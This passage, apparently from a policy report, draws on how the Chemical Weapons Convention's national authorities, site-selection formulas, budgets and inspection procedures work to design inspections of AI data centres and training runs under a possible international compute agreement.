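If an AI agreement followed the CWC, a national authority would match those customer lists. The OPCW deals with governments, and each government deals with its own companies. The OPCW can't fine a chemical company or order it to admit inspectors.

The OPCW works through national authorities partly because only countries can join the treaty, so only countries have obligations to the OPCW. In practice, it also needs their help. When a plant manager turns inspectors away, the country's government has to go to court or call the police. National officials also know the local companies, language and law. The British authority deals with hundreds of organizations a year, most of which the OPCW will never visit.

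### What Article VII requires

Article VII of the Convention requires each member to forbid people on its territory to do anything the treaty prohibits, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. According to an OPCW checklist for legislators, the penalties must also apply to a country's own citizens abroad. Each member must also designate or establish a National Authority as its point of contact and, as the OPCW explains, report the laws it has passed.

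The article doesn't say which ministry should do the work, how heavy the penalties should be or how independent the authority should be from the rest of the government. It also lets each country act through its own constitutional processes, which can be slow. The United States ratified the treaty in April 1997 but had no implementing law until October 1998. The arms control researcher Amy Smithson complained in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998) that American chemical companies had no guidelines for meeting their obligations in the meantime. AI developers move too fast for an 18-month gap, so an AI agreement should require countries to pass their access laws before they join.

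### Three national authorities

In the United States, the State Department is the National Authority and sends the company written notice of an inspection. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, leads the American "host team" at private sites, but not at sites that the Departments of War or Energy own or lease. According to the bureau's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, BIS asks whether the company consents to the inspection, seeks a warrant if it refuses, and offers to help it prepare. During the visit, the host team's leader decides whether the inspectors' requests are reasonable. BIS also protects trade secrets that the company has identified.

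In Britain, a single office in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero collects the declarations and works with the OPCW. British law requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to provide information and admit inspectors, whereas under American law the first step is to seek consent. The department recorded five inspections in 2025, three at sites that make ordinary organic chemicals and two at Porton Down, the government's defense laboratory.

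India created a separate authority with much stronger powers. Under the Government of India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000), the authority can close a company or cut off its electricity and water. Enforcement officers can enter a building to check a declaration, and in some cases can break down a door without a warrant if they suspect an offense. Obstructing an inspection carries a prison sentence of one year to life. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification* lists 383 industry inspections between 1997 and June 2024.

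The three national authorities differ mainly in what happens to a company that refuses an inspection. None of them is independent of its government. Even India's, which is a separate body, is subject to central government control.

### The American conditions

The Senate approved the CWC by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions attached. The implementing law added further limits on inspections.

Under the U.S. Code, a company can refuse a routine inspection "for any reason or no reason". The government must then get an administrative warrant, which requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. A judge must issue the warrant promptly if the government shows that the plant is subject to inspection, that the OPCW chose it by the treaty's procedures, and that the visit stays within limits on purpose, length and frequency. Anyone who willfully keeps the inspectors out after the warrant is issued breaks the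 law.

Senator Orrin Hatch defended the warrants as a protection for Americans whose businesses foreign officials would enter, according to the Congressional Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* (1997). The warrants do little to hinder routine inspections. A Schedule 3 plant gets five days' notice, which should be enough for a judge to go through a short list, although the 48 hours for a Schedule 2 site could be tight.

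In the United States, a challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Senator Pete Domenici wanted this requirement in order to prevent frivolous requests. But the country asking for the inspection may have only a satellite photograph, or intelligence that it won't share with an American court, and there may be only 12 hours to make the case. The requirement could therefore block an inspection of an undeclared site, which routine inspections don't cover.

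The law also bars the government from requiring companies to waive constitutional rights to get a contract. Several leading AI developers sell to the government, so applying the same restriction to AI would rule out an easy way to get their consent to inspections in advance.

The President can deny an inspection of any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection may threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2003 that nothing in the CWC permits this, and described the power as a way to protect national security and companies' secrets. Smithson thought the power unnecessary because the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the treaty's own safeguards for secrets.

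Senator Joe Biden supported the bill but warned that using the power would, with few exceptions, violate the treaty. He argued that other countries would follow the example even if no president ever used the power, and he expected China to do so. This is the most damaging of the American conditions because a government with an illegal weapons program would have every reason to call the program a matter of national security.

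Inspectors may not send samples from the United States to a foreign laboratory. The Senate worried that a sample could reveal a company's proprietary chemistry. The ban does not affect most visits, because inspectors bring their own equipment and rarely need a second analysis. In a disputed case, though, other governments would have to rely on tests done on American soil to show whether the United States had cheated.

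The US Congress exempted unlisted organic chemicals that form as incidental by-products, mainly to spare paper manufacturers the cost of monitoring their waste. Biden objected that monitoring waste is one of the least intrusive ways to tell whether a plant needs a closer look. Companies can also claim compensation from the government for trade secrets lost through inspections. Once a company has made an initial case, the government has to disprove it. This may make inspections more acceptable to companies, but it gives officials a financial reason to show inspectors as little as possible.

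India's law, passed less than two years after the American one, also bars inspectors from sending samples abroad. It lets the government refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility to protect national security or economic interests. This power covers far fewer sites than the President's, but the grounds for using it are broader because they include economic interests. Biden and Smithson had warned about this kind of similarity, though it doesn't prove that India copied the United States.

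### Who could do the job for AI

| Place | Likely body | What it can compel | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | BIS, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as tester | Records of chip exports | No general right to test models or enter data centers |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Nothing; developers cooperate voluntarily | No legal powers of its own |
| European Union | The Commission's AI Office | Documents and access to models, including source code | No explicit right to enter data centers; military and national security uses are exempt |
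| China | Cyberspace Administration of China, with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Inspections of public AI services and explanations of their training data | The main rules on generative AI exempt models not offered to the public |

BIS is the obvious American candidate for this role, since it already hosts OPCW inspectors and controls exports of AI chips. But its export powers don't cover a training run on chips that stay in the country. The reporting rule it proposed in 2024 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lapses unless Congress renews it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also in the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with developers, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. As of December 2026, no federal law appears to let officials enter a data center just to check what its chips are being used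 for.

The UK AI Security Institute has plenty of experience testing new models, but no British law appears to oblige a developer to cooperate with it. Parliament could fix that by copying the access duty in the Chemical Weapons Act.

The EU's AI Office has the clearest powers over developers and can appoint outside experts to help evaluate a model. But an inspector accounting for 100,000 chips also needs access to the building that houses them.

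China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies that offer it to the public to cooperate with government inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. The rules could exclude models that a company keeps for internal research or builds for the army. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which licenses data centers, also houses China's CWC office, so it has experience with international inspectors.

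All four would probably need new laws before they could bring foreign inspectors into a data center against the owner's wishes. The American warrant procedure for routine inspections is a good template. A judge could check that the site has more chips than the threshold and that the inspectorate chose it properly, without deciding whether the site's AI models are dangerous.

### Certifying regulators instead of inspecting companies

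*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, proposes an international organization that would certify jurisdictions without sending foreign inspectors into companies. The organization would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulator enforced them, while the regulator would oversee the companies. Countries without a certificate would face trade restrictions. The proposal borrows from civil aviation, where an international agency audits national aviation authorities instead of airlines.

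Certification would be cheaper than direct inspection, because the organization would need to understand a few dozen regulators instead of thousands of data centers. It would also keep foreign inspectors away from model weights, which might make it acceptable to the United States and China. Countries with few large data centers could meet the standard without hosting regular foreign inspections.

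An auditor can find good laws, trained staff and tidy files at a regulator that is too close to the companies it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration had all of these when it let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Withdrawing a certificate is also a drastic step, and other countries would hesitate to take it against the United States or China because their own companies depend on American models or Chinese hardware.

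*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes nearly the opposite approach. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and the United States and China could each run independent checks until satisfied. The paper accepts that this might leak sensitive information.

The CWC lies between the two. Governments collect the declarations and escort the inspectors, but the inspectors see the plant for themselves. For AI, certification might be enough in countries where no company trains models above Tier 4. Sites that train Tier 2 models need direct inspection, and most of these sites are likely to be in the two countries that would be hardest to decertify.

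### When a government shields its companies

A government usually gains little by protecting a pesticide maker that breaks the CWC, but it might gain a lot by protecting an AI developer whose models support its economy, armed forces and intelligence agencies. The national authority could do this without lying, by asking few questions about a declaration or deciding that an inspector's request was unreasonable. If the leader of the host team closed one hall to inspectors, and that hall held 5% of the chips at the 100,000-chip site, those 5,000 chips could do about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, enough for several Tier 3 runs.

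The usual reply is that international inspectors check the government's work as well as the company's. The OPCW, not the National Authority, chooses which declared plants to visit, and its inspectors write their own findings. They also visit government sites such as Porton Down. If an AI inspectorate had foreign chip makers' sales records, a government that wanted to hide imported chips would need the seller's help or a convincing explanation of where they went.

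Routine inspection works reasonably well when the site is declared and some of the evidence comes from outsiders. It works much less well when a government and a company run a secret project together, because they can leave the site out of the declaration and routine inspectors will have no reason to go there. An insider exposed the undeclared Novichok program. A secret AI project might use domestically made chips, electricity from a military base and staff with security clearances, leaving few outsiders who could report it. Foreign intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would have to find it, and inspecting it would require a challenge inspection, which the host government might refuse.

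The reply also fails if a government can refuse access to a declared site without consequences. No agreement can force the United States or China to admit inspectors, but it can expose and penalize a refusal. Inspectors could record the closed hall's 44 million chip-hours as unexplained in the site's compute account, whatever reason the government gave. Other members could then suspend chip sales to the site until inspectors had seen the hall.

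## Choosing sites, setting frequency and staffing the inspectorate

The OPCW chooses which plants to inspect, because a government given the choice would pick its most compliant ones. For OCPFs, which get most of the visits, it uses a weighted random draw.

### How the OPCW picks a chemical plant

Under the method in the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011), the Secretariat gives every OCPF a relevance score by multiplying five numbers, N¹·⁵ × M × G × P × A.

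| Factor | What it measures | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | Plants on the site that make unlisted organic chemicals | The number of plants |
| M | Yearly output | 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, otherwise 1 |
| G | Type of product | 1, 3 or 7; pesticides and medicines get 7 |
| P | Phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine in the products | 7 if at least one plant makes such a chemical, otherwise 1 |
| A | Time since the last inspection | A tenth for each year, up to 1 |

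A pesticide site that has four plants, one of which makes a phosphorus compound, and produces 5,000 tonnes a year scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1, or 1,176, if inspectors have never been there. A site with a single plant making 500 tonnes of a soap ingredient scores 1. The largest producers get a lower M than medium-sized ones, presumably because a plant that large is usually built for one product and is hard to convert.

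The Secretariat then divides each country's uninspected OCPFs into thirds by score. The top third goes into Pool A, the middle third into Pool B and the bottom third into Pool C. Sites that inspectors have already visited go into Pool D. Pool A receives 85% of first-time inspections, Pool B 10% and Pool C 5%. By 2015, a fifth of all OCPF inspections were repeat visits to Pool D sites, according to *Data Analytics and the CWC*, by two OPCW officials (Gülay and Forman, 2015). That left Pool A with 85% of the other four fifths, or about 70% of the total.

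Within each pool, the draw favors sites in countries that have few of them. A country gets one geographic point plus half the square root of its number of sites in the pool, so 100 sites earn 6 points and 4 sites earn 2. Its technical points come from the same formula, with the sum of its sites' scores in place of the number of sites. The country's chance in each draw is the average of its share of all the geographic points and its share of all the technical points. Its sites split the geographic part of that chance equally and the technical part in proportion to their scores.

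No site can have more than two inspections a year. Each country's annual limit is three inspections plus 5% of its total number of declared Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can therefore get up to eight inspections a year, and any country with 340 or more can get up to 20. In a country with 1,000 sites, each site would be inspected at most once every 50 years on average.

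The score depends on declarations, so a late declaration can keep a site out of the draw and an inaccurate one can put it in the wrong pool. The OPCW meant the method to be temporary. The Convention says the selection should take account of proposals from member countries, but those countries had not agreed how to do that when the OPCW adopted the method. The Secretariat was still calling it interim in 2023.

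### A score that matters less than it seems

The Secretariat reports to members on how the method performs. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) gives median scores for the 2022 selection of 55 in Pool A, 9 in Pool B and 1 in Pool C. Sites scoring at least 100 made up 22% of all OCPFs open to inspection but 40% of those selected, so the pools steer inspectors toward more relevant plants.

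Within a pool, the score has little effect. Sites scoring below 10 were 14% of Pool A that year but 25% of the sites selected from it. The square roots are probably the main reason. Suppose Pool A held only two countries, one with 100 sites scoring 100 each and the other with a single site scoring 3. The single site would be about 13 times as likely to be selected as any one of the 100. It would be in Pool A only because the Secretariat ranks sites within each country rather than worldwide.

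Members want inspections spread widely, with at least half of the countries that have inspectable industrial sites, and preferably 60%, receiving one each year. The 2022 plan included inspections in 42 of 79 such countries, or 53%. The number of inspections still varied a lot among countries with similar numbers of sites. Those with between 105 and 160 sites were due between two and nine inspections.

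Three quarters of the 79 countries also had few or no uninspected OCPFs left, and the Secretariat expected that in a few years only four or five would still have many. The national limit is most likely to block further visits in those four or five countries, so more of the inspections will have to be repeat visits in other countries.

### How many inspections, and at what price

Before the pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year. Gülay and Forman give the 2015 split as 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 42 at Schedule 2 sites, 19 at Schedule 3 sites and 169 at OCPFs. The number fell during the pandemic and was still only 200 for both 2024 and 2025. In November 2025, the OPCW (2025) approved 210 for 2026 and a return to 241 for 2027.

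In 2015 there were 4,278 OCPFs open to inspection, and the average site had a 4% chance of a visit each year, or one visit every 25 years. If the number of sites and the share of inspections going to OCPFs are still about the same, a total of 210 inspections a year lowers the chance to 3.4%, or one visit every 29 years. British figures are roughly similar, with three OCPF inspections in 2025 among 66 declaring organizations.

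The 2026 budget has €33.2 million for verification. Dividing this by 210 industry inspections gives €158,000 each, but the true cost must be well below that, because the same money pays for checking declarations, running the laboratory and inspecting old chemical weapons and the sites where they were made. The OPCW's *Programme Performance for the Year 2024* (2025) counts 29 inspections of these weapons and sites. It also lists the team that identifies who used chemical weapons in Syria among the verification staff.

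The difference between the two years is a better guide to the cost of one more inspection. The 2027 budget includes 31 more inspections and €963,000 more for verification, or about €31,000 for each extra inspection. This estimate is rough, since other verification costs could have risen or fallen at the same time.

The comparison supports India's case for 241 inspections every year. India argued in *Administrative and Financial Matters* that the OPCW could afford 241 in 2026 without increasing its budget in cash terms, as it planned to do in 2027. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India repeated that 241 had been the established practice before the pandemic and urged the Secretariat to make sure it carried out the full number in 2027. In its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government also welcomed the return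 to 241.

India is probably right that 31 more inspections would fit into a budget of €83 million. But a budget frozen in cash terms shrinks with inflation, and the Secretariat blames more than a decade of lost purchasing power for its "precarious financial circumstances" before 2024. Even after its budget rose that year, it paused work on its system for analyzing verification data because it was short of staff. Extra inspections would not be worth neglecting the data used to select sites.

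The figures for 2027 were preliminary. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists an Executive Council decision of 7 October 2026 on a new draft budget for that year. As of early December, it was unclear whether the figure of 241 had changed.

### The 2026 funding crisis

By then the OPCW had the more urgent problem of a budget shortfall. On 23 November 2026, its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the year's budget was missing. The United States owed most of the missing money, Deutsch (2026) reported for Reuters in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. Dallafior wrote in an email to staff that the largest payer had not yet made its full contribution for 2026. In October, Koblentz (2026) had warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted funding for finding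 and destroying chemical weapons.

*禁止化學武器組織總幹事：財務陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暫停部分工作* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, put the shortfall at about €20 million. It quoted Dallafior as having ordered every unit of the Secretariat to pause operations from 1 December while the Secretariat took stock and reconsidered its plans for 2027. Dallafior also suggested that the pause could be avoided if the missing money arrived soon.

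An order to every unit would cover industry inspections, but it isn't clear whether any were canceled. If the 210 inspections for 2026 were spread evenly over the year, a one-month pause would affect about 17. A longer pause would do much more damage, and the OPCW has little to fall back on. The target for its late-payment reserve is €8–9 million, which is less than half the shortfall and would cover five to six weeks of spending. When members adopted the budget in November 2025, 32 of them were already behind on their contributions.

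Late payment may be the most worrying part of the precedent for an AI agreement. The United States put inspections at risk in every country just by paying its contributions late, without having to turn away an inspector or invoke the President's power to deny access. The United States and China would probably be the largest contributors to an AI inspectorate and host most of the sites, so either could weaken it in the same way, perhaps while its inspectors were asking awkward questions.

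A levy on chips would make the inspectorate less dependent on governments' yearly payments. At $25 a year for each H100-equivalent, four million chips would bring in $100 million a year, more than the OPCW's entire budget. The annual fee is less than 0.1% of the price of a $30,000 chip, so companies would hardly notice it. They would pay the inspectorate directly, so a government could stop the money only by ordering its companies to break the agreement. A reserve equal to a year's spending would give the other members time to respond if one did.

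### Three hundred sites and a hundred inspections

No international register lists the world's AI data centers, so any count is an estimate. Baker and colleagues assumed four million H100s worldwide in 2025. If the average site above the Tier 4 line had about 13,000 of them, there would be 300 sites, or 800 if the average were 5,000. Companies have since installed many more chips but also built much larger sites, so 300 is a working estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

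With 300 sites and 100 inspections a year, the average site would have a one-in-three chance of being inspected each year, compared with 4% or less for a chemical plant. Its chance of going five years without an inspection would be only 13%, compared with more than 80% for the average OCPF. If the inspectorate had the same €33.2 million for verification as the OPCW, it could spend up to €332,000 on each inspection, twice the OPCW's ceiling. It would need the extra money because a site with 100,000 chips and a long list of jobs to explain would take more work to inspect than a resin factory.

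The CWC's rules for allocating inspections would waste much of this advantage. Suppose one country had 150 of the 300 sites, another had 75, and 25 others had three each. If the CWC's national limit applied to every site, the first country could receive only 10 inspections a year, the second 6, and each of the small countries 3. Inspectors would visit each data center in the two large countries about once every 14 years on average, but could visit every one in the small countries each year. The limits would also prevent nine of the 100 inspections from taking place.

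This limit makes some sense for the CWC, where thousands of similar plants are spread across dozens of countries and those with the largest chemical industries would otherwise host inspectors constantly. In AI, a few countries have most of the relevant chips. Their governments might still want a limit, but it should rise in proportion to the compute they host rather than stop at 20.

Weighting most selections by the number of chips at each site would be better. For 80 of the 100 inspections, a site's chance of selection could be proportional to its share of the four million chips. For the other 20, every site could have the same chance.

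| Site | Expected visits | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 chips | 2.1 a year | 6 months |
| 10,000 chips | 0.27 a year | 4 years |
| 1,000 chips | 0.09 a year | 12 years |

A developer might respond by dividing a prohibited run among 20 of the smallest sites. Inspectors would have an 84% chance of visiting at least one of them in a year, but they would then have to recognize that the jobs there were part of a larger run. That would be hard without run numbers and customer records from the other sites.

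The inspectorate could also adjust each site's chance of selection with a score, as the OPCW does. Sensible factors would include fast links between chips, chip-hours left unexplained in the compute account, and time since the last visit. The inspectorate should compare sites worldwide, because if it ranked sites within each country, a country with three harmless data centers would always have one in the top pool. The score should also draw on electricity bills and chip sales as well as the company's own declaration, since a company that knows the formula could otherwise tailor its declaration to get a low score.

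Even two visits a year would rarely catch a training run in progress. The run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the 100,000-chip site lasts 29 days, so the chance that at least one of two randomly timed visits falls within it is about 16%. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes less than three days, the chance is below 2%. Inspectors would therefore nearly always have to rely on records. Monthly visits would be more likely to catch the longer run but would mean 3,600 inspections a year. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear material, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

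### Sensors first, inspectors second

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, propose continuous monitoring. A global network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with readings that companies volunteer from their own equipment. Inspectors would visit when the data looked odd or a government asked them to, and would make routine visits only to sites in the top tier.

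The proposal came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 that used a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In that database, international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as countries that inspect each other directly. The IAEA has cameras and seals at nuclear sites, and the nuclear test ban organization has a network of 337 monitoring facilities. These examples show that international bodies can run such systems. They don't show that the systems would work for AI, because a disguised training run may look like ordinary work, while an underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground even if the host doesn't cooperate.

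The most original part of the plan is an automatic right of challenge. Countries are reluctant to request a challenge inspection of a powerful state or its allies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let an anomaly in the compute data trigger the inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation. Even then, the host could refuse entry.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the proposal allows for. If the monitoring flagged each of 300 innocent sites on just 1% of days, it would produce about 1,100 false alarms a year, 11 times the 100 visits the inspectorate could make. Staff would have to ask the company for logs first and send a team only if the answer was unconvincing. If that settled 95% of the alarms, the rest would still use up 55 visits. A less sensitive alarm would save visits but make it easier to hide a run.

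Some of the data would also be unreliable, because companies could alter the readings they volunteer. The inspectorate could get more reliable readings by installing and reading a tamper-resistant power meter at each site. It would need 300 meters, far fewer than the number of inspectors needed for monthly visits. But owners would have to allow a permanent foreign device on their premises, which is more than most chemical companies have had to accept.

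Some visits should stay random even with good sensors. If inspectors responded only to alarms, an operator who learned what triggered them could avoid inspection by keeping a secret run just below that level. The OPCW reserves a few inspections for its least relevant plants for a similar reason, to preserve some deterrence everywhere. With 55 visits going to alarms, the AI inspectorate would have 45 left for random visits.

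### Paying and keeping inspectors

OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI developers earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. A chemist who inspects plants for the OPCW has fewer attractive job offers from industry than someone who can tell whether an AI training log is genuine.

If each of the 100 inspections took six people four weeks, including preparation and the report, the inspectorate would need about 55 inspectors working 44 weeks a year. Paying them $130,000 each would cost $7 million a year, and paying them $1 million each would cost $55 million. That $55 million is more than the OPCW's verification budget, but only 40% of the $139 million that a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs at $2 per chip-hour. The governments and companies behind such an agreement could afford it, but it might be harder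 to persuade diplomats to approve salaries several times their own.

Most of the team could be data-center engineers and auditors, who can count chips, read power meters and compare job logs with invoices, and are much cheaper to hire than top AI researchers. One or two specialists on each team could look for faked training records. National bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute could lend these specialists for a year or two, though an inspector on loan from a government may be suspected of working for it.

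The OPCW also limits service to seven years. Such a limit brings in people with fresh experience and lets people from more countries hold the jobs. But even if 100 inspectors all stayed for the full seven years, the organization would have to replace about 14 a year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the rule for a continuing loss of expertise.

A seven-year limit on service would probably matter less for AI specialists, since many would leave sooner for better pay and those who stayed would need constant retraining. The bigger concern would be where they went next, because an inspector who had seen how one developer trains its models would be valuable to its competitors. Banning inspectors from working for any inspected company for two years after they left would reduce that risk, but it would rule out most of the obvious employers, so the inspectorate might have to keep paying them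 during the ban. If 11 of the 55 inspectors left each year and each received $500,000 a year during the ban, the inspectorate would be paying 22 former inspectors at any one time, at a cost of $11 million a year.

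## Carrying out an inspection

OPCW teams at chemical plants usually have two to four inspectors, or up to six if they plan to take samples. They carry out the steps of an inspection in much the same order at every plant, and most steps have a time limit.

### Notice and arrival

| Tier | Minimum notice | Longest inspection | Records that inspectors check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before arrival in the country | No fixed limit | Three previous years and the current one |
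| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 96 hours | Three previous years and the current one |
| Schedule 3 and OCPF | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | Previous year and the current one |

The government has one hour to acknowledge the notice. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention then sends officers ahead to help the company prepare. The time limits don't include the company's opening briefing or the extra day inspectors get at the end to write up their findings. The treaty lets inspectors ask to work around the clock, but according to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, they try to keep to the plant's normal hours. A 24-hour inspection may therefore amount to little more than one working day.

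The inspectors fly to an airport the host country has designated, and the government must get them to the plant within 12 hours. At the airport, officials read the mandate, the Director-General's written order for the inspection. They also check the team's equipment, which travels in sealed bags, against an approved list, and can turn away anything that isn't on it.

### Briefing, tour and access

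At the plant, the company has up to three hours to brief the inspectors, though in Britain one hour is usually enough. Inspectors arrive knowing almost nothing about how the plant makes its products, so staff explain the processes, hand out a map and list the chemicals on site. After a tour, often by car, the inspectors propose a plan and agree on it with their hosts.

Where inspectors can go depends on how the company has drawn the boundary of its "plant site". A plant site is one or more plants under a single operator, plus shared facilities such as laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment. The boundary is usually the fence, but if several firms share a chemical complex, it may include only the part that the declaring operator runs. To identify the operator, BIS looks at who controls the budget and plans production, which may not be the owner. It expects the company to support its boundary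 with documents.

Inside the boundary, inspectors concentrate on the declared plants. At a Schedule 2 site, the government must also let them into other areas to clear up a question, although it can limit what they see there. At a Schedule 3 site or OCPF, both sides have to agree on how far that access goes. Inspectors typically ask to visit control rooms, stores, workshops, first-aid rooms and disused plants. They can't operate any equipment, but they can ask staff to carry out a task, such as taking stock, while they watch.

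Inspectors can also interview anyone who works at the site, with a government representative in the room. Under the treaty's verification rules, published by the OPCW, the representative can object that a question is irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the inspectors give the government the question in writing, and they can record any refusal in their report.

### Signs of Schedule 1 work

Inspectors try to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals by looking for precautions that the declared products don't require. Filters on the ventilation of a laboratory or workshop can stop toxic vapor from escaping. Sensitive gas detectors, sealed control rooms and unusually heavy protective gear suggest that staff are worried about very small leaks. Reactors lined with glass or built from special nickel alloys can withstand the corrosive chemicals that go into nerve agents. Inspectors also note any armed guards,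 dogs and razor wire, check whether the plant's neighbors are houses or a government installation, and ask for the address of the nearest hospital.

None of these signs proves much alone, since drug companies, for instance, also use glass-lined reactors. Inspectors would be more concerned about a detergent factory that had several of the signs and no convincing explanation. BIS advises companies to point out what is missing as they show inspectors around. This is sensible because a team with one day may not have time to look everywhere.

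### The material balance

At Schedule 2 sites, inspectors check for diversion with a material balance:

opening stock + production + receipts = use + shipments + losses + closing stock

The OPCW's *Schedule 2B Mass Balance for Non-Diversion* first calculates the balance without losses, then uses losses to explain any difference. In one example, a plant imports a Schedule 2 precursor and dilutes it to 30% or less, a concentration at which the chemical no longer counts toward the balance.

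| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening stock | 12.5 | 10.5 | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| Imports | 20.0 | 18.0 | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| Diluted to 30% or less | 22.0 | 16.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| Calculated closing stock | 10.5 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The inspectors measure 4.2 tonnes in the tanks instead of 4.0. The extra 0.2 tonnes is 5% of the stock but only 0.3% of the 77.5 tonnes that the plant has had to account for since the start of 2016. A badly calibrated scale or an unrecorded delivery could explain the difference.

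A balance can also show no discrepancy at a plant that is cheating. If the company diluted 13 tonnes in 2019, diverted two and recorded all 15 as diluted, the tanks would hold the amount calculated from the records. Inspectors therefore trace some of the figures back to individual batch records, invoices and delivery notes. To hide the two tonnes, the company would also have to invent batches of the diluted product and customers who bought them.

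BIS considers spot checks sufficient for the lighter tiers, but the British guide tells Schedule 3 companies to expect a material balance as well. The treaty gives inspectors access to records at these sites only if they and the host country agree that it would help, so how closely they check may depend on the country.

### Samples, findings and departure

The treaty calls for sampling at Schedule 2 sites and makes it optional at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. In practice the OPCW samples only occasionally, mostly at Schedule 2 sites. Plant staff take the sample while inspectors watch, and the host can keep part of it. The team analyzes it on site if possible, in about 20 square meters of laboratory space. If a sample goes to outside laboratories, at least two must test it.

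The Bureau of Industry and Security tells American companies that the inspectors give no pass or fail grade. They fill in a form that sets each declared figure beside the one they verified, discuss the draft with the company and the government, and sign it within 24 hours of finishing the inspection. The OPCW then sorts problems by how serious they are:

- Small errors, such as a wrong address, lead to a request for further information in the next declaration.
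- An undeclared plant or a badly wrong figure is an "issue requiring further attention", and the government has to correct the declaration.
- An "uncertainty" means that inspectors could not complete the balance, or did not see enough to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals.

Officials check the team's equipment again before the team leaves. The inspectors have 10 days to finish their report, which must reach the Director-General, with any government comments, within 30 days. If an uncertainty remains after the Director-General has asked the government to explain it, the matter goes to the Executive Council.

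### The same visit at a data center

A data center inspection could follow the same order, starting with a briefing on the building, its power supply, its network and its largest jobs. The boundary of the inspected site would need a different rule. If inspectors set it by who operates the equipment, a developer could hide a cluster in the next hall under another company's name. It would be safer to include everything on the same power connection or private network, whoever runs it. Unrelated tenants would then have to show that their machines were separate.

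The inspectors' first job would be to count the chips. In the OPCW's (2016) report template for Schedule 1 facilities, inspectors choose containers, weigh them and compare the contents with the records. Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar check for chips, which could carry unique identifiers that inspectors compare with the declared inventory. At ten minutes each, opening all 12,500 servers at the 100,000-chip site would take one inspector more than 2,000 hours, while opening a random sample of 60 would take ten hours. If 5% of the servers didn't match the inventory, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

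Inspectors would have to check the inventory in both directions. They would choose some servers from the list and find them in the hall, to expose missing or swapped chips, and choose others in the hall and look them up on the list, to expose undeclared servers. They could then put a numbered seal on each server they had opened, as the IAEA does with containers of nuclear material, so that the next team could tell whether anyone had opened it since.

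During the tour, inspectors could look for equipment that doesn't fit the declared work. The provider would need to explain very fast links between servers it says it rents to unrelated customers, or a power cable or backup generator that bypasses the meters. Baker and colleagues think inspectors may have to search for such cables and generators. They also suggest a meter on the power supply to each server, because a single meter for the building shows only the total and can't show that a particular server was busy when the log listed it as idle.

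Inspectors would next examine the job logs, which list who ran what, on which chips and when. They could trace a declared training run's total compute to individual jobs, and compare those jobs with the code, the saved versions of the model and the power readings. They could also rerun a random part of the training on trusted chips, which is the closest equivalent to taking a chemical sample. Repeating a thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would occupy 1,000 H100s for about three days, so the result would come too late for a 24-hour visit.

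For rented chips, inspectors could compare the provider's logs with its invoices and ask some customers how much computing they bought. A fake customer might have an invoice but would struggle to produce a product, a bank record or an engineer who could describe the work.

Interviews would need the biggest change from the CWC's procedure. The staff who manage a cluster are among those most likely to know about secret work on it, but few would mention it in front of their own government. Baker and colleagues propose that the company regularly send relevant staff to an office the inspectors control. Each visit would last the same time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. Inspectors would ask whether the declaration matched what each person knew. Governments would have to give up the right to sit in on these interviews, which they might resist more than a chip count.

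### Records an operator could falsify

| Record | Possible falsification | What could catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip inventory | Leaving out servers, or listing working ones as scrapped | Random counts, manufacturers' sales records |
| Job log | Deleting a secret job or labeling it as work for users | Power readings for each server, network traffic |
| Training record | Claiming more computing than the run used | Repeating parts of the run, searching for duplicate jobs |
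| User requests | Inventing requests, or answering them with a smaller model than declared | Customers' own records, repeating a sample of requests |
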